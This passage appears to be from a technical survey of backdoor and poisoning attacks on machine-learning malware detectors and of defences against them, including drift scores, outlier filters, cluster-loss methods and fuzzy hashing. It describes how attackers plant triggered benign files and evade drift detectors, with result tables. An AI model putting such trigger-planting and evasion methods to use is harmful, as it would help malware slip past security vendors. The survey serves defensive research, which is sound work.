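Transcendent, the successor to Transcend, takes its drift score from the classifier itself. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a file fits a class. For a linear model, files close to the decision boundary get high scores. For boosted trees, the score comes from the model's output probability.

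The vendor calculates these scores for a set of labelled calibration files. A new file's p-value for a class is the share of that class's calibration files that fit at least as poorly:

p = (calibration files in the class with an equal or higher nonconformity score) / (all calibration files in the class).

Credibility is the p-value for the class that the classifier predicts. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. The table shows three invented files that a classifier labels benign. The calibration set has 25 benign and 25 malicious files.

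| File | Benign files that fit at least as poorly | Malicious files that fit at least as poorly | Credibility | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| B | 15 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

File B fits both classes about equally well. File C fits neither, yet its confidence is 1, so confidence alone would be a poor measure of drift. Transcendent rejects a prediction when its credibility is below the threshold for the predicted class. Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of files.

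The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the data used in "Transcending Transcend". The quickest version in that paper sets aside part of the training data for calibration and took 11.5 hours. Another version, which took about 36 hours, divides the data into ten parts, calibrates on each in turn and takes a majority vote.

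Transcendent was tested on a linear model trained on Android apps from 2014 and applied to apps from the following four years. The model's average F1 was 0.48 on all apps and 0.95 on those that the voting version of Transcendent accepted. Rejecting apps by the model's output probability instead raised F1 only to 0.53. On average, Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, few enough for analysts to check.

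In the other two versions, the rejected apps had an F1 of 0, which means the classifier would have labelled every rejected malicious app benign. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified all the rejected apps, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps correctly labelled benign. The rejected apps may have included some of these, and a clean-label attacker's apps could be among them.

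### How drift scores select training data

In active learning, analysts label only selected files. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) cites research in which this cut labelling costs to as little as an eighth. But the score that selects those files also determines what the next model learns.

Choosing the most drifted files for labelling can concentrate poison in the newly labelled data. Suppose a vendor receives 100,000 files, and analysts label the 500 with the highest drift scores. An attacker supplies 100 of the files, or 0.1%, all harmless and containing a trigger. Random selections of 500 files would include, on average, one of the attacker's files for every two selections. If all 100 rank among the 500 most drifted, they make up 20% of the newly labelled data. The analysts correctly label them benign, so the review doesn't stop the attack unless someone notices what the files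 have in common.

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls it crucial to retrain on drifted samples while discarding adversarial ones. A drift score alone can't separate the two, because both may be unlike the training data. Limiting how many of the 500 places go to one source would help against an attacker with few accounts.

Before retraining, the attacker wants the planted harmless files to have high drift scores so that the vendor selects them. After retraining, malware with the trigger needs low scores so that analysts don't inspect it. Harmless files that resemble malware worked best for planting backdoors in boosted trees. They probably also have low credibility in Transcendent, which would make the vendor more likely to select them.

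### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks on CADE and Transcendent in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026). In their setup, a vendor uses a neural network to detect malware and one of these two systems to detect drift. Analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files from a later month and block any malware they find. Those 500 are about 8% of that month's 6,212 files in BODMAS and 12% of the 4,103 in AndroZoo. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and its drift score keeps it out of the 500.

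The attacker knows 10% of the benign files and 10% of the malware in the original training set, and uses them to train a substitute model, either a neural-network classifier or an autoencoder like CADE's. The attacker then searches for one set of feature changes that makes malware look benign. The same changes are the trigger in the planted harmless files, which keep their correct labels. The attacker can only increase feature values, and in BODMAS can change only the 17 features that earlier work considered safe to alter. In AndroZoo, the attacker can add any feature, which is less realistic.

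Yang, Lie and Papernot averaged the results over 30 runs. The next table covers only the classifier and gives the percentage of malware with the trigger that the classifier labelled benign. The rows with no planted files come from their separate evasion tests, which used the same method to choose the changes. The limits for BODMAS apply after scaling each feature to between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and limit on changes | Planted files | Substitute: classifier | Substitute: larger autoencoder | Substitute: smaller autoencoder |
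|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, limit 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 |
| BODMAS, limit 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 87.1 |
| BODMAS, limit 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 91.3 |
| BODMAS, limit 0.25 | 0 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| BODMAS, limit 0.25 | 1,000 | 85.5 | 82.1 | 73.7 |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 0 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 4,000 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.3 |

On BODMAS, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time with 100 planted files, but the same kind of change succeeded 96% to 100% of the time without any poisoning, so it is hard to tell how much the planted files contributed. With the smaller autoencoder as the substitute, the attack did worse after poisoning. Poisoning helped most clearly on AndroZoo with 50 changed features, where 4,000 planted files raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points. A success rate that counted only malware detected by a clean model, as in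 the study by Utomo and colleagues, would have separated the effect of the poisoning from that of the changes.

#### Why more poison sometimes helped less

Planting more files sometimes lowered the attack's success rate against the classifier and drift detector together. This happened with CADE and with a version of Transcendent built on the same kind of autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute it to the autoencoder's other task, rebuilding each file from its compressed version, which requires it to keep the planted files distinguishable from one another. There is limited room around the benign centre, so as more files are planted, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards. Malware with the trigger moves outwards too, so CADE gives it a higher drift score.

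Their measurements support this explanation in some cases. On BODMAS, when both the attacker and the vendor used the smaller autoencoder, the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 planted files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a trigger from a substitute classifier, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. In the larger autoencoder, which has more capacity, it fell for all three kinds of trigger. But on AndroZoo it rose even in the larger autoencoder, perhaps because that dataset has more files and features to represent.

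The experiment also differs from normal retraining in that every sample the vendor added to the original training set was poisoned, to isolate the effect of poisoning. A real selection of 500 drifted files would include new malware and ordinary new software. Those files might weaken the association between the trigger and the benign label, or use some of the autoencoder's capacity and push the planted files further out. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. Either way, a vendor shouldn't rely on attackers planting too many files, since an attacker who tests on a substitute can choose a smaller number.

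The two detectors also respond differently to large changes in malware. In CADE, extreme feature values can move a file far past the benign centre, where it counts as drifted. Transcendent measures distance from the decision boundary, so the same file can look like a very typical benign one. Attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's internal layer instead of an autoencoder trained to keep the classes apart. A vendor could use both scores and inspect files that either one flags, though Yang, Lie and Papernot tested each detector separately.

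Their description of CADE divides by the median distance instead of the MAD. If their program does the same, it could rank drifted files differently from the original system, because the two formulas adjust differently for the spread of each class.

### Evasion designed to limit drift

An attacker can also include low drift as a goal when altering malware. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, did this for a neural network trained on BODMAS. Their attacker has full access to the model and chooses feature changes that minimise

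(error in getting the benign label) + α × (difference from the original malware).

They used three measures of difference to compare the classifier's output scores for malware before and after the changes. This is a batch comparison and doesn't involve CADE or Transcendent. The table shows the results when each standardised feature could change by at most 0.1.

| Measure of difference | Malware labelled benign | Population stability index |
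|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 58.5% | 0.299 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.1% | 0.076 |

Euclidean distance kept drift lowest but prevented almost all evasion. The classifier was a little over 95% accurate, so it might have missed about 3% of unmodified malware.

Acharya and Zhang conclude that maximum mean discrepancy makes attacks easier to detect. This holds for the very small changes in their main comparison, where only 3% to 4% of malware evaded the classifier. With larger changes, using the measure helped the attacker considerably. When features could change by 0.2, an attack that used it got 94.9% of the malware through, with a stability index of 0.333. An attack that used no measure of difference had nearly the same index (0.328) but got only 22.4% through.

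Every attack that let most malware through had a drift score above 0.25, the usual threshold for a substantial change. However, the altered batch contained only adversarial files, whereas a real batch would contain mostly ordinary ones. The researchers also changed feature lists without checking whether working malware could have those values.

### Labels assigned by the model itself

Pseudo-labels are labels that a classifier assigns to its own training data. It usually assigns them only to files it classifies with very high confidence. This is the opposite of drift-based selection, which favours unfamiliar files.

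Pseudo-labels can harm a classifier even without an attacker. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself with pseudo-labels. Its performance held up for most of a two-year test but fell in the last four months, when it began training on too many of its own wrong labels. Its drift check rejected more correct predictions than it kept, perhaps because it compared new apps with too small a sample of old ones.

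ADAPT tries to prevent this with separate confidence thresholds for benign files and malware. Each month it updates each threshold by the rule

new threshold = λ × (average confidence for that class) + (1 − λ) × (old threshold).

ADAPT's best starting thresholds for boosted trees on one Android dataset were 0.97 for labelling an app benign and 0.70 for labelling it malware. Alam and colleagues set the benign threshold higher because evasive malware can look benign. As a result, ADAPT mislabelled a larger share of benign apps than of malware, and its errors on benign apps increased after about four years.

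They warn that an attacker who adds crafted samples to the unlabelled data could make the model reinforce its own wrong predictions. They call defence against such targeted poisoning an open challenge and didn't test it. The combined triggers described by Severi and colleagues would probably suit this attack, because they already make a file look benign. Once malware with the trigger scored above 0.97 for the benign class, it could enter the next training set with a false benign label. An attacker who wanted to cause a false alarm on a rival's program would face a lower threshold, a malware probability of 0.70.

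An attacker might also exploit the updating rule by submitting many files that the model barely classifies as benign, which would lower the average benign confidence and therefore the threshold. A vendor could prevent this by setting a minimum threshold.

Pseudo-labels may be worth less to a vendor that already has analysts. Alam and colleagues combined ADAPT with 50 analyst labels a month on two Android datasets. Compared with analyst labels alone, adding pseudo-labels raised F1 from 81.3% to 81.7% on one dataset and from 88.7% to 89.4% on the other. On the second dataset, the share of malware missed fell from 15.8% to 9.6%, but the share of benign apps falsely flagged rose from 0.36% to 0.79%.

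## Removing outliers and suspicious clusters in feature space

Whereas a drift score compares each file with older data, an outlier filter examines all the files in a new training set together. This helps against backdoors because the planted files share the trigger's values. Those values may be rare, place the planted files close together, or shift them all in the same direction away from other benign files. Isolation forest can detect the first pattern, HDBSCAN the second and spectral signatures the third. The vendor runs the filter on the files labelled benign, deletes the ones it flags and trains on the rest.

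### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate one file from the others. To build each tree, the program draws a small random sample of files, usually 256. It picks a feature at random, picks a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, and splits the files there. It repeats this on each part until every file is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. If a file needs *h* cuts on average over all the trees, its outlier score is

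2^(−h/c),

where *c* is the number of cuts expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 files. A file that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76.

Suppose ordinary files have version numbers from 0 to 10 and the planted files all have version 38. When a tree cuts on the version, the cut-off has a 74% chance (28/38) of falling between 10 and 38, which separates the planted files from all the others. The tree must still separate the planted files from one another, but if they make up 2% of the benign files, a sample of 256 contains only about five. If the trigger's values are common, no single cut separates the planted files from the rest.

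The method also needs a short list of features. Severi and colleagues considered 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features safe to change. Even a trigger that used all 17 would cover less than 1% of the total, so most random cuts would miss it. When they ran an isolation forest on the full list, it found only about 1% of the planted files. They therefore kept only the 32 features that mattered most to the model, assuming the attacker would target those.

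### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN groups files that lie in dense regions and leaves the remaining files outside any cluster. The documentation of hdbscan, a software library that implements the method, describes five steps:

1. The program finds each file's core distance, which is the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. Files in sparse regions have large core distances.
2. It replaces the distance between files *a* and *b* with max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}. Two isolated files that are 1 apart but have core distances of 3 and 4 now count as 4 apart, while files in a dense region keep roughly their original distances.
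3. It joins all the files into one network, using the links with the smallest total length.
4. It removes the links one at a time, longest first, so the network breaks into smaller groups. If a piece has fewer files than a chosen minimum, the program treats those files as having dropped out of the larger group.
5. It keeps the groups that last longest. A group's stability is Σ(λ_p − λ_birth), where λ is 1/distance, λ_birth is its value when the group split off, and λ_p is its value when file *p* left the group. The program keeps a group if its stability exceeds the combined stability of the groups inside it.

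For example, if 1,000 planted files split off from the rest at a distance of 2 and stay together until the distance is 0.5, their stability is 1,000 × (2 − 0.5) = 1,500.

An attacker can avoid forming a separate cluster by planting fewer files than the minimum cluster size, which Severi and colleagues set at 3,000. Ordinary software also forms clusters, for example from successive versions of one program, so the vendor still has to decide which clusters are poisoned.

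Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) propose a test for whether a cluster contains a backdoor trigger in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. They subtract the average of a few vetted samples from the average of a cluster with the same label, then add the difference to vetted samples from other classes. If the model now gives most of those samples the cluster's label, the cluster probably contains a trigger. They evaluated the test on image classifiers. In a malware detector, it might also flag harmless clusters, because adding a benign cluster's features to malware could make the model label it benign even when those features are genuine signs of benign software.

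### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction that the planted samples share. Their method starts by training a neural network on all the data, including any poison. For each label, it takes the list of numbers *r* that one of the network's later layers produces for each sample, and subtracts the average list *r̄*. It then finds the direction *v* in which these lists vary most and gives each sample the outlier score

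((r − r̄) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.

The method works only if the poison determines *v*. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned and their mean lies a distance Δ from the clean samples' mean, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the means. Suppose the poison makes up 2% of the benign files, and the clean files have a variance of 1 in the direction where they vary most. At a distance of 5, the poison adds only 0.49, so *v* may still reflect ordinary differences between programs. At a distance of 10, it adds 1.96 and probably determines *v*. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups separate if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance. For 2% poison, this means a distance of about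 17σ, though the method can also work at shorter distances.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, 250 mislabelled images were enough to create a backdoor in a network trained with 5,000 clean images per class. The filter often removed all the poisoned images, but it failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw images instead of the features computed by the network's internal layers. Boosted trees have no such layers, although a record of the leaves each file reaches could serve a similar purpose.

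Later versions changed the score. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction wasn't always enough and combined the scores for ten. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) leaves out the squaring and flags only samples that score well above the mean. Because *v* can point either towards the poison or away from it, this version could miss planted samples with large negative scores.

### The first trials on malware

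Severi and colleagues tested all three filters on their own backdoors, using the 32 most important features. They planted 6,000 files, or 1% of the training set, with triggers limited to the 17 safe features. The table shows two of their attacks on boosted trees. Without a filter, the model caught 59.4% of malware with the rare-value trigger and 83.2% of malware with the combined trigger, whose values occur together in real benign files.

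| Trigger | Filter | Planted files removed | All benign files removed | Triggered malware caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99.2% |
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 74.2% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 71.2% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
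| Combined | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |

The paper calls the fourth column "goodware removed", but the figures probably include the planted files, because the spectral total stays at 45,000 no matter how many planted files the filter caught. If so, the isolation forest removed every file with the rare-value trigger, along with about 5,200 clean files, less than 2% of the benign data.

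The other two filters did much worse than the detection rates suggest. The spectral filter removed 15% of the benign files, and deleting that share of all files at random would have caught about 900 of the 6,000 planted ones. The filter caught 962 with the rare-value trigger and only 328 with the combined trigger. HDBSCAN removed about 38% of the benign files but only 27% of the planted ones when the combined trigger was used.

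The number of planted files removed is a better measure of these defenses than the change in detection, because retraining by itself may change detection rates considerably. For the neural network, HDBSCAN removed about half of the files with the rare-value trigger, yet detection of the triggered malware fell from 41.0% to 35.1%. The spectral filter removed only 904 files with the combined trigger, and the network's detection rate rose from 84.6% to 96.9%.

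### Trigger values that filters miss

In their study of trigger values, Utomo and colleagues also measured how well filters catch the planted files at a 1% poison rate. They repeated each test three times. They kept the trigger features the same on each dataset and varied the values. The isolation forest used 32 features and flagged 2% of the files.

Each cell gives the attack success rate without a filter, followed by the isolation forest's poison recall, both as percentages.

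| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, random benign files | EMBER 2018, malware-like benign files | EMBER 2024, random benign files | EMBER 2024, malware-like benign files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 16 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Combined trigger | 47 / 0.1 | 87 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 72 / 3 |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 29 / 4 | 79 / 1 | 11 / 3 | 99 / 10 |
| High values (95th percentile) | 46 / 26 | 94 / 6 | 10 / 23 | 93 / 29 |
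| Values from typical benign files | 6 / 0 | 43 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 67 / 0 |

The isolation forest removed all the poisoned files whose trigger used the rarest values. Against the combined trigger, it did about as well as deleting 2% of the files at random, and sometimes worse.

With random benign files, this stealth lowers the attack's success rate, as in the earlier trials. Planting the trigger in harmless files that resemble malware largely avoids that drop. On EMBER 2024, it raised the success rate from 11% to 99% for low-influence values that occur together, while the filter still caught only 10% of the poison. The gain is less certain for some other triggers, such as the combined trigger, whose 72% success rate has a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

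The other two filters followed a similar pattern. When the planted files resembled malware, HDBSCAN removed 64% to 77% of those with Severi's two independent triggers, but only 27% to 44% of those with high values or low-influence values that occur together. The spectral filter removed 59% to 98% of the first group and 1% to 10% of the second. It did far better on the independent triggers than in Severi's trials, even though it deleted only 2% of the files, possibly because Utomo and colleagues first put all the features on a common scale. Without that step, a feature with large numbers, such as file size, can determine the direction of greatest variation.

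A vendor should expect worse results than these, because the 2% setting suits a 1% poison rate, which a vendor would not know. The figures also come from feature lists rather than working programs. Utomo and colleagues report poison recall but not how many clean files the filters removed, although the 2% limit keeps that number small for two of the three filters.

### Adding clusters in order of loss

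Harmless files that resemble malware can pass an isolation forest, but a model trained without them will often misclassify them. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) base a defence on these errors in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. They assume that the attacker can't change labels, so all the poison is among the benign files, and that the trigger uses influential features. They also assume that poisoned clusters are small, so the largest cluster is clean.

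The defence's main advantage over many earlier methods is that it does not need a set of vetted files. The researchers first tried other methods, including selective amnesia, which makes a neural network forget its training and then retrains it on clean data. On network traffic, it reduced an attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, but only when the vendor had a set of vetted data equal to 5% of the training set.

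For Windows programs, the new defence works as follows:

1. A decision tree ranks the features, and the defender keeps the top 16.
2. OPTICS, another density-based method, clusters the benign files on those features.
3. The defender trains a model on the largest cluster and all the malware, then measures its average loss on each remaining cluster. Loss is a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. For a benign file, it is −ln(1 − p), where *p* is the predicted probability that the file is malicious. A file with a *p* of 0.1 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a *p* of 0.8 has a loss of 1.61.
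4. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, retrains and measures again. This continues until 80% of the clusters are in the training set.
5. The defender either deletes the remaining clusters or patches them, which means replacing the values of their most influential features with values from accepted files.

Another rule measures how each cluster's loss changes when the cluster joins the training set. A poisoned cluster's loss tends to stay high until the model trains on that cluster, then fall sharply. The rule flags a cluster if its loss falls unusually far compared with the clusters already accepted.

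The next table gives attack success rates under this alternative rule. The target was a LightGBM model trained on about 60,000 EMBER files, and each figure is an average over two random starting points.

| Trigger | Poison rate | No defence | Suspicious clusters deleted | Suspicious clusters patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| Independent | 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
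| Independent | 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| Independent | 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | – |
| Combined | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Combined | 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Combined | 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |
| Combined | 4% | 49.0% | 1.5% | – |

Deletion worked against both types of trigger, including the combined one that defeated the earlier filters. Patching made the combined trigger more effective. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues don't explain why, but patching fills the most important features of unusual benign files with borrowed values, which may make the model less reliable on malware with altered values.

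Deletion also removes rare legitimate software. The models trained after deletion falsely flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of benign files, compared with 1.7% to 1.8% after patching. Both rates are far too high for a commercial product, so the experiment can't show how the defence would perform at a realistic threshold.

Filtering harmed a neural network that detected botnet traffic much more. After the defender discarded the last 20% of the clusters, the network's F1 was only 46% to 65%, while a boosted-tree model's was 86% to 97%. For boosted trees, the alternative rule kept F1 near 97%, but most attacks with at least 0.5% poison still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time. A vendor would have to find out which rule suits its own data, which is difficult without known poison to test on.

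An attacker who knows about the defence could include some unimportant features in the trigger. The planted files might then no longer cluster together, but this would probably weaken the backdoor. The study describes this attack but doesn't test it.

### Incompatibility clustering

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, group samples by what a model learns from them, without measuring distances between features. Two sets are incompatible if training on one doesn't improve predictions on the other. To make this exact, they define ε(S | T; α) as the expected error on set *S* of a model trained on a random share α of *S* and *T* combined. *T* is incompatible with *S* if

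ε(S; α) ≤ ε(S | T; α),

so that adding *T* doesn't reduce the error on *S*. They prove that if clean and poisoned data are incompatible in this way, the smallest set with the lowest possible error contains only one kind.

Finding that set exactly would take too long, so the method approximates it. It trains a model on a random part of the data, keeps the samples with the lowest loss, and repeats this with a smaller set each time. It then removes the final set from the data and starts again on what remains, until the whole dataset is divided. Next, it trains one model on each set. Each model votes for every set on which it gets more than half the labels right, with its vote weighted by the size of its training set. The defender keeps the sets that receive more than half of the total vote. The method requires the poison to make up less than half of the data.

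Jin and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and counted a defence as successful if the trigger then worked less than 1% of the time. It succeeded in 134 of 165 tests, including 50 of 55 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of a class but only 36 of 55 when the attacker had poisoned 20%. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and stayed near 94% on a set of traffic signs.

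The method succeeded in 41 of 45 tests where the poisoned samples had correct labels, but this may not carry over to malware. The voting step relies on a model trained on clean data doing no better than guessing on poisoned data. In the image attacks, the attacker first distorted each picture to resemble other classes. A planted program with a combined trigger is benign and looks it, so clean models would label it correctly and vote to keep it. The method is more likely to work against harmless files that resemble malware.

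### Ensemble filters

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues describe Deep Partition Aggregation, an ensemble method in which the vendor splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each part and classifies every new file by majority vote. Each planted file can affect only one model, so the vendor can prove that a small number of planted files won't change the result. With 250 parts, the guarantee covered half of the CIFAR-10 images against at most nine added or deleted training samples, but attacks on malware classifiers have used hundreds or thousands.

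In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) used an ensemble to check files before training. They first simulated an attack on a vendor that retrains a LightGBM detector on incoming files. The attacker knows roughly which features the vendor uses, but not its model or private data, and trains a random forest as a substitute model on public EMBER 2024 data. The poison is real malware to which the attacker adds imported functions or sections copied from benign programs. In the main test, all of these files enter the training set falsely labeled benign.

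The researchers used EMBER 2024 data and a reduced set of 12,500 program files. They looked for near-duplicates with TLSH, a fuzzy hash. The table shows how the detector performed on separate test files after each attack.

| Added to each malicious file | Poison rate | Malware caught | Benign files falsely flagged | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 |
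| 2 imports | 2.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 |
| 2 sections | 5.8% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.993 |
| 2 imports and 2 sections | 5.2% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.993 |
| 5 imports and 5 sections | 6.7% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.992 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.7% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 |

Dolejš and colleagues conclude that small changes to the imports do the most damage, because the altered files stay close to the detector's decision boundary. But much of the apparent damage may come from the detector's threshold, which had risen from 0.60 to 0.79 and which the vendor could lower again. The share of malware caught fell by almost nine points, but false alarms fell too, and there was hardly any change in the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks malware above benign files across all thresholds.

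The added imports also had little effect by themselves, getting only 2.9% of the malicious files past the substitute model, which had already missed about 30% of the files before they were altered. The detector's performance stayed stable when the poisoned samples had correct labels, so the attack depended on the false labels.

The filter consists of three LightGBM models trained on data separate from the detector's. One uses the distribution of byte values, another uses text strings and imported libraries, and the third uses the file's structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree on its label. The filter caught 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, which had eight imports and eight sections added. On its own, the structural model caught 94.2% of them, the byte model 25.0%, and the model based on strings and imports 18.4%.

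The ensemble kept 84.5% of the clean data, so the vendor would lose or have to review the other 15.5%. In a batch of 100,000 clean files, that is 15,500 files, which would take one analyst about 194 days to review at the 80 files a day that Amalapuram and colleagues estimate. The loss could be greater among benign files, because the byte model alone misclassified 17.6% of those in the test set. The structural model misclassified only 4.8%, so using it alone might catch nearly as much poison while flagging much less of the clean data.

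The 95.6% figure is for the most heavily altered files, but the files with two added imports reduced detection most. Dolejš and colleagues describe import changes as highly detectable too, but they tested only one round of poisoning and don't report how the detector performs after retraining on filtered data. A clean-label attack would probably be harder for this filter to catch, because the three models may all correctly agree that a planted harmless file is benign.

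## Fuzzy hashing and static similarity

Outlier filters work on feature lists, but a vendor that also has the files can compare their bytes and may find that 5,000 new samples are slight variations of one program. Near-duplicates are a problem even without an attacker. Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues (2023) warn in *EMBERSim* that training on them can bias a detector towards certain types of attack.

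A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 gives each file a short digest that identifies it. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest completely, so comparing digests can't show that two files are nearly the same. A fuzzy hash is a short digest that stays similar when a file changes slightly. A vendor can compare stored digests without reading the files again (*Optimizing ssDeep for use at scale*, Virus Bulletin, 2015). The best-known fuzzy hashes for malware are ssdeep and TLSH.

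### ssdeep

ssdeep cuts a file into pieces and keeps one character for each piece. Pagani, Dell’Amico and Balzarotti (2018), in *Beyond Precision and Recall*, and Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025), in *Bytewise approximate matching*, describe how it works:

1. A window of seven bytes moves through the file one byte at a time. Wherever the bytes in the window meet a certain condition, ssdeep ends one piece and starts the next. It adjusts the condition to the file's size, aiming for about 64 pieces.
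2. It hashes each piece and keeps six bits of the result, written as one of 64 characters. These characters form the digest.
3. It makes a second digest from pieces about twice as long. Two files are comparable only if they have digests with the same typical piece length, so their sizes must be similar.
4. To compare two digests, it counts the edits that would turn one into the other and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the closest match. The score is 0 if the digests have no run of seven characters in common.

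Because the boundaries between pieces depend on the file's content, inserting a byte at the start usually changes only the first piece. With fixed-length pieces, the extra byte would shift all the later boundaries and change every piece.

Suppose a program has 40 pieces and someone changes a few bytes in the middle of the tenth. Only one of the digest's 40 characters changes, and the score remains high. If the changes instead fall in pieces 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35, the digests still agree on 35 characters, but no run of matching characters is longer than six, so the score is 0.

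### TLSH

TLSH counts how often short byte sequences occur in a file, regardless of where they appear. It moves a five-byte window through the file, and a hash function assigns the contents of each window to some of 128 buckets. TLSH then ranks the buckets by count and gives each a code from 0 (the lowest quarter) to 3 (the highest).

This example uses eight buckets. Changing one block of the file moves ten counts from bucket C to bucket B.

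| Bucket | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count before | 40 | 55 | 62 | 70 | 81 | 90 | 104 | 130 |
| Code before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Count after | 40 | 65 | 52 | 70 | 81 | 90 | 104 | 130 |
| Code after | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Codes that differ by one step add 1 to the distance between the files, codes that differ by two steps add 2, and codes that differ by three steps add 6. Here B and C each add 1, for a distance of 2. TLSH also adds a penalty if the files differ in length.

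Two files with random codes differ by an average of 1.625 per bucket, or 208 over all 128 buckets. A distance above 300 usually means the files are unrelated, so researchers often convert a distance *x* into a similarity of (300 − *x*)/3, with a minimum of 0. On that scale, unrelated files of the same size score about 31. Jakobs and colleagues found that such pairs can score 50, so a score of 50 is not evidence that two programs are related.

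### Imports, structure, strings and code

Other methods compare particular parts of a program. An import hash is a cryptographic hash of the list of functions that a Windows program imports from other files, so two programs match only if their lists are identical. Pehash similarly hashes selected header fields, including those that describe the layout of the file's sections.

Strings, the readable text in a file, can also link programs. *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) studies strings that appear in only one malware family. MCRIT, a tool from Fraunhofer FKIE, compares code one function at a time and ignores memory addresses, which often change when the rest of a program changes. In *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* (2025), Karbab and Debbabi summarise a program's instructions as a short list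 of numbers and group programs with similar lists.

The table shows what usually survives three common changes. Some entries come from the tests described below, and others follow from how the method works.

| Method | After recompiling with other settings | After packing | After adding data to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | Often no match | No match | Match if the addition is small |
| TLSH | Match if the settings are similar | No match | Match if the addition is small |
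| Import hash | Match if the list stays the same | Matches other programs with the same packer | Match |
| pehash | Match if the layout stays the same | May match other programs with the same packer | Match |
| Strings | Mostly match | Packing hides most strings | Match |
| Code, by function | Partial match | Packing hides the code | Match |

A vendor can recover some of these matches by unpacking files first. Packing hides a program's own imports and replaces them with the packer's short list, so unrelated programs can have the same import hash.

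### Accuracy and speed

A tiny change to a program can alter bytes throughout the file. Pagani and colleagues inserted instructions that do nothing into a program with over 150,000 instructions, and in some cases two were enough to reduce a similarity score to 0. The insertions moved a later part of the program, which changed the references to it across eight sections. Windows programs are less affected than Linux programs because their sections start at multiples of 512 bytes, and small insertions often fit into the unused space.

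When Pagani and colleagues made one-line changes to a program's source code, TLSH similarity scores stayed between 96 and 100, while ssdeep's ranged from 0 to 100. They also made four kinds of change to the source code of two malware programs, Mirai and Grum. ssdeep scored 0 for all eight variants, including those in which only the address of the attacker's server had changed.

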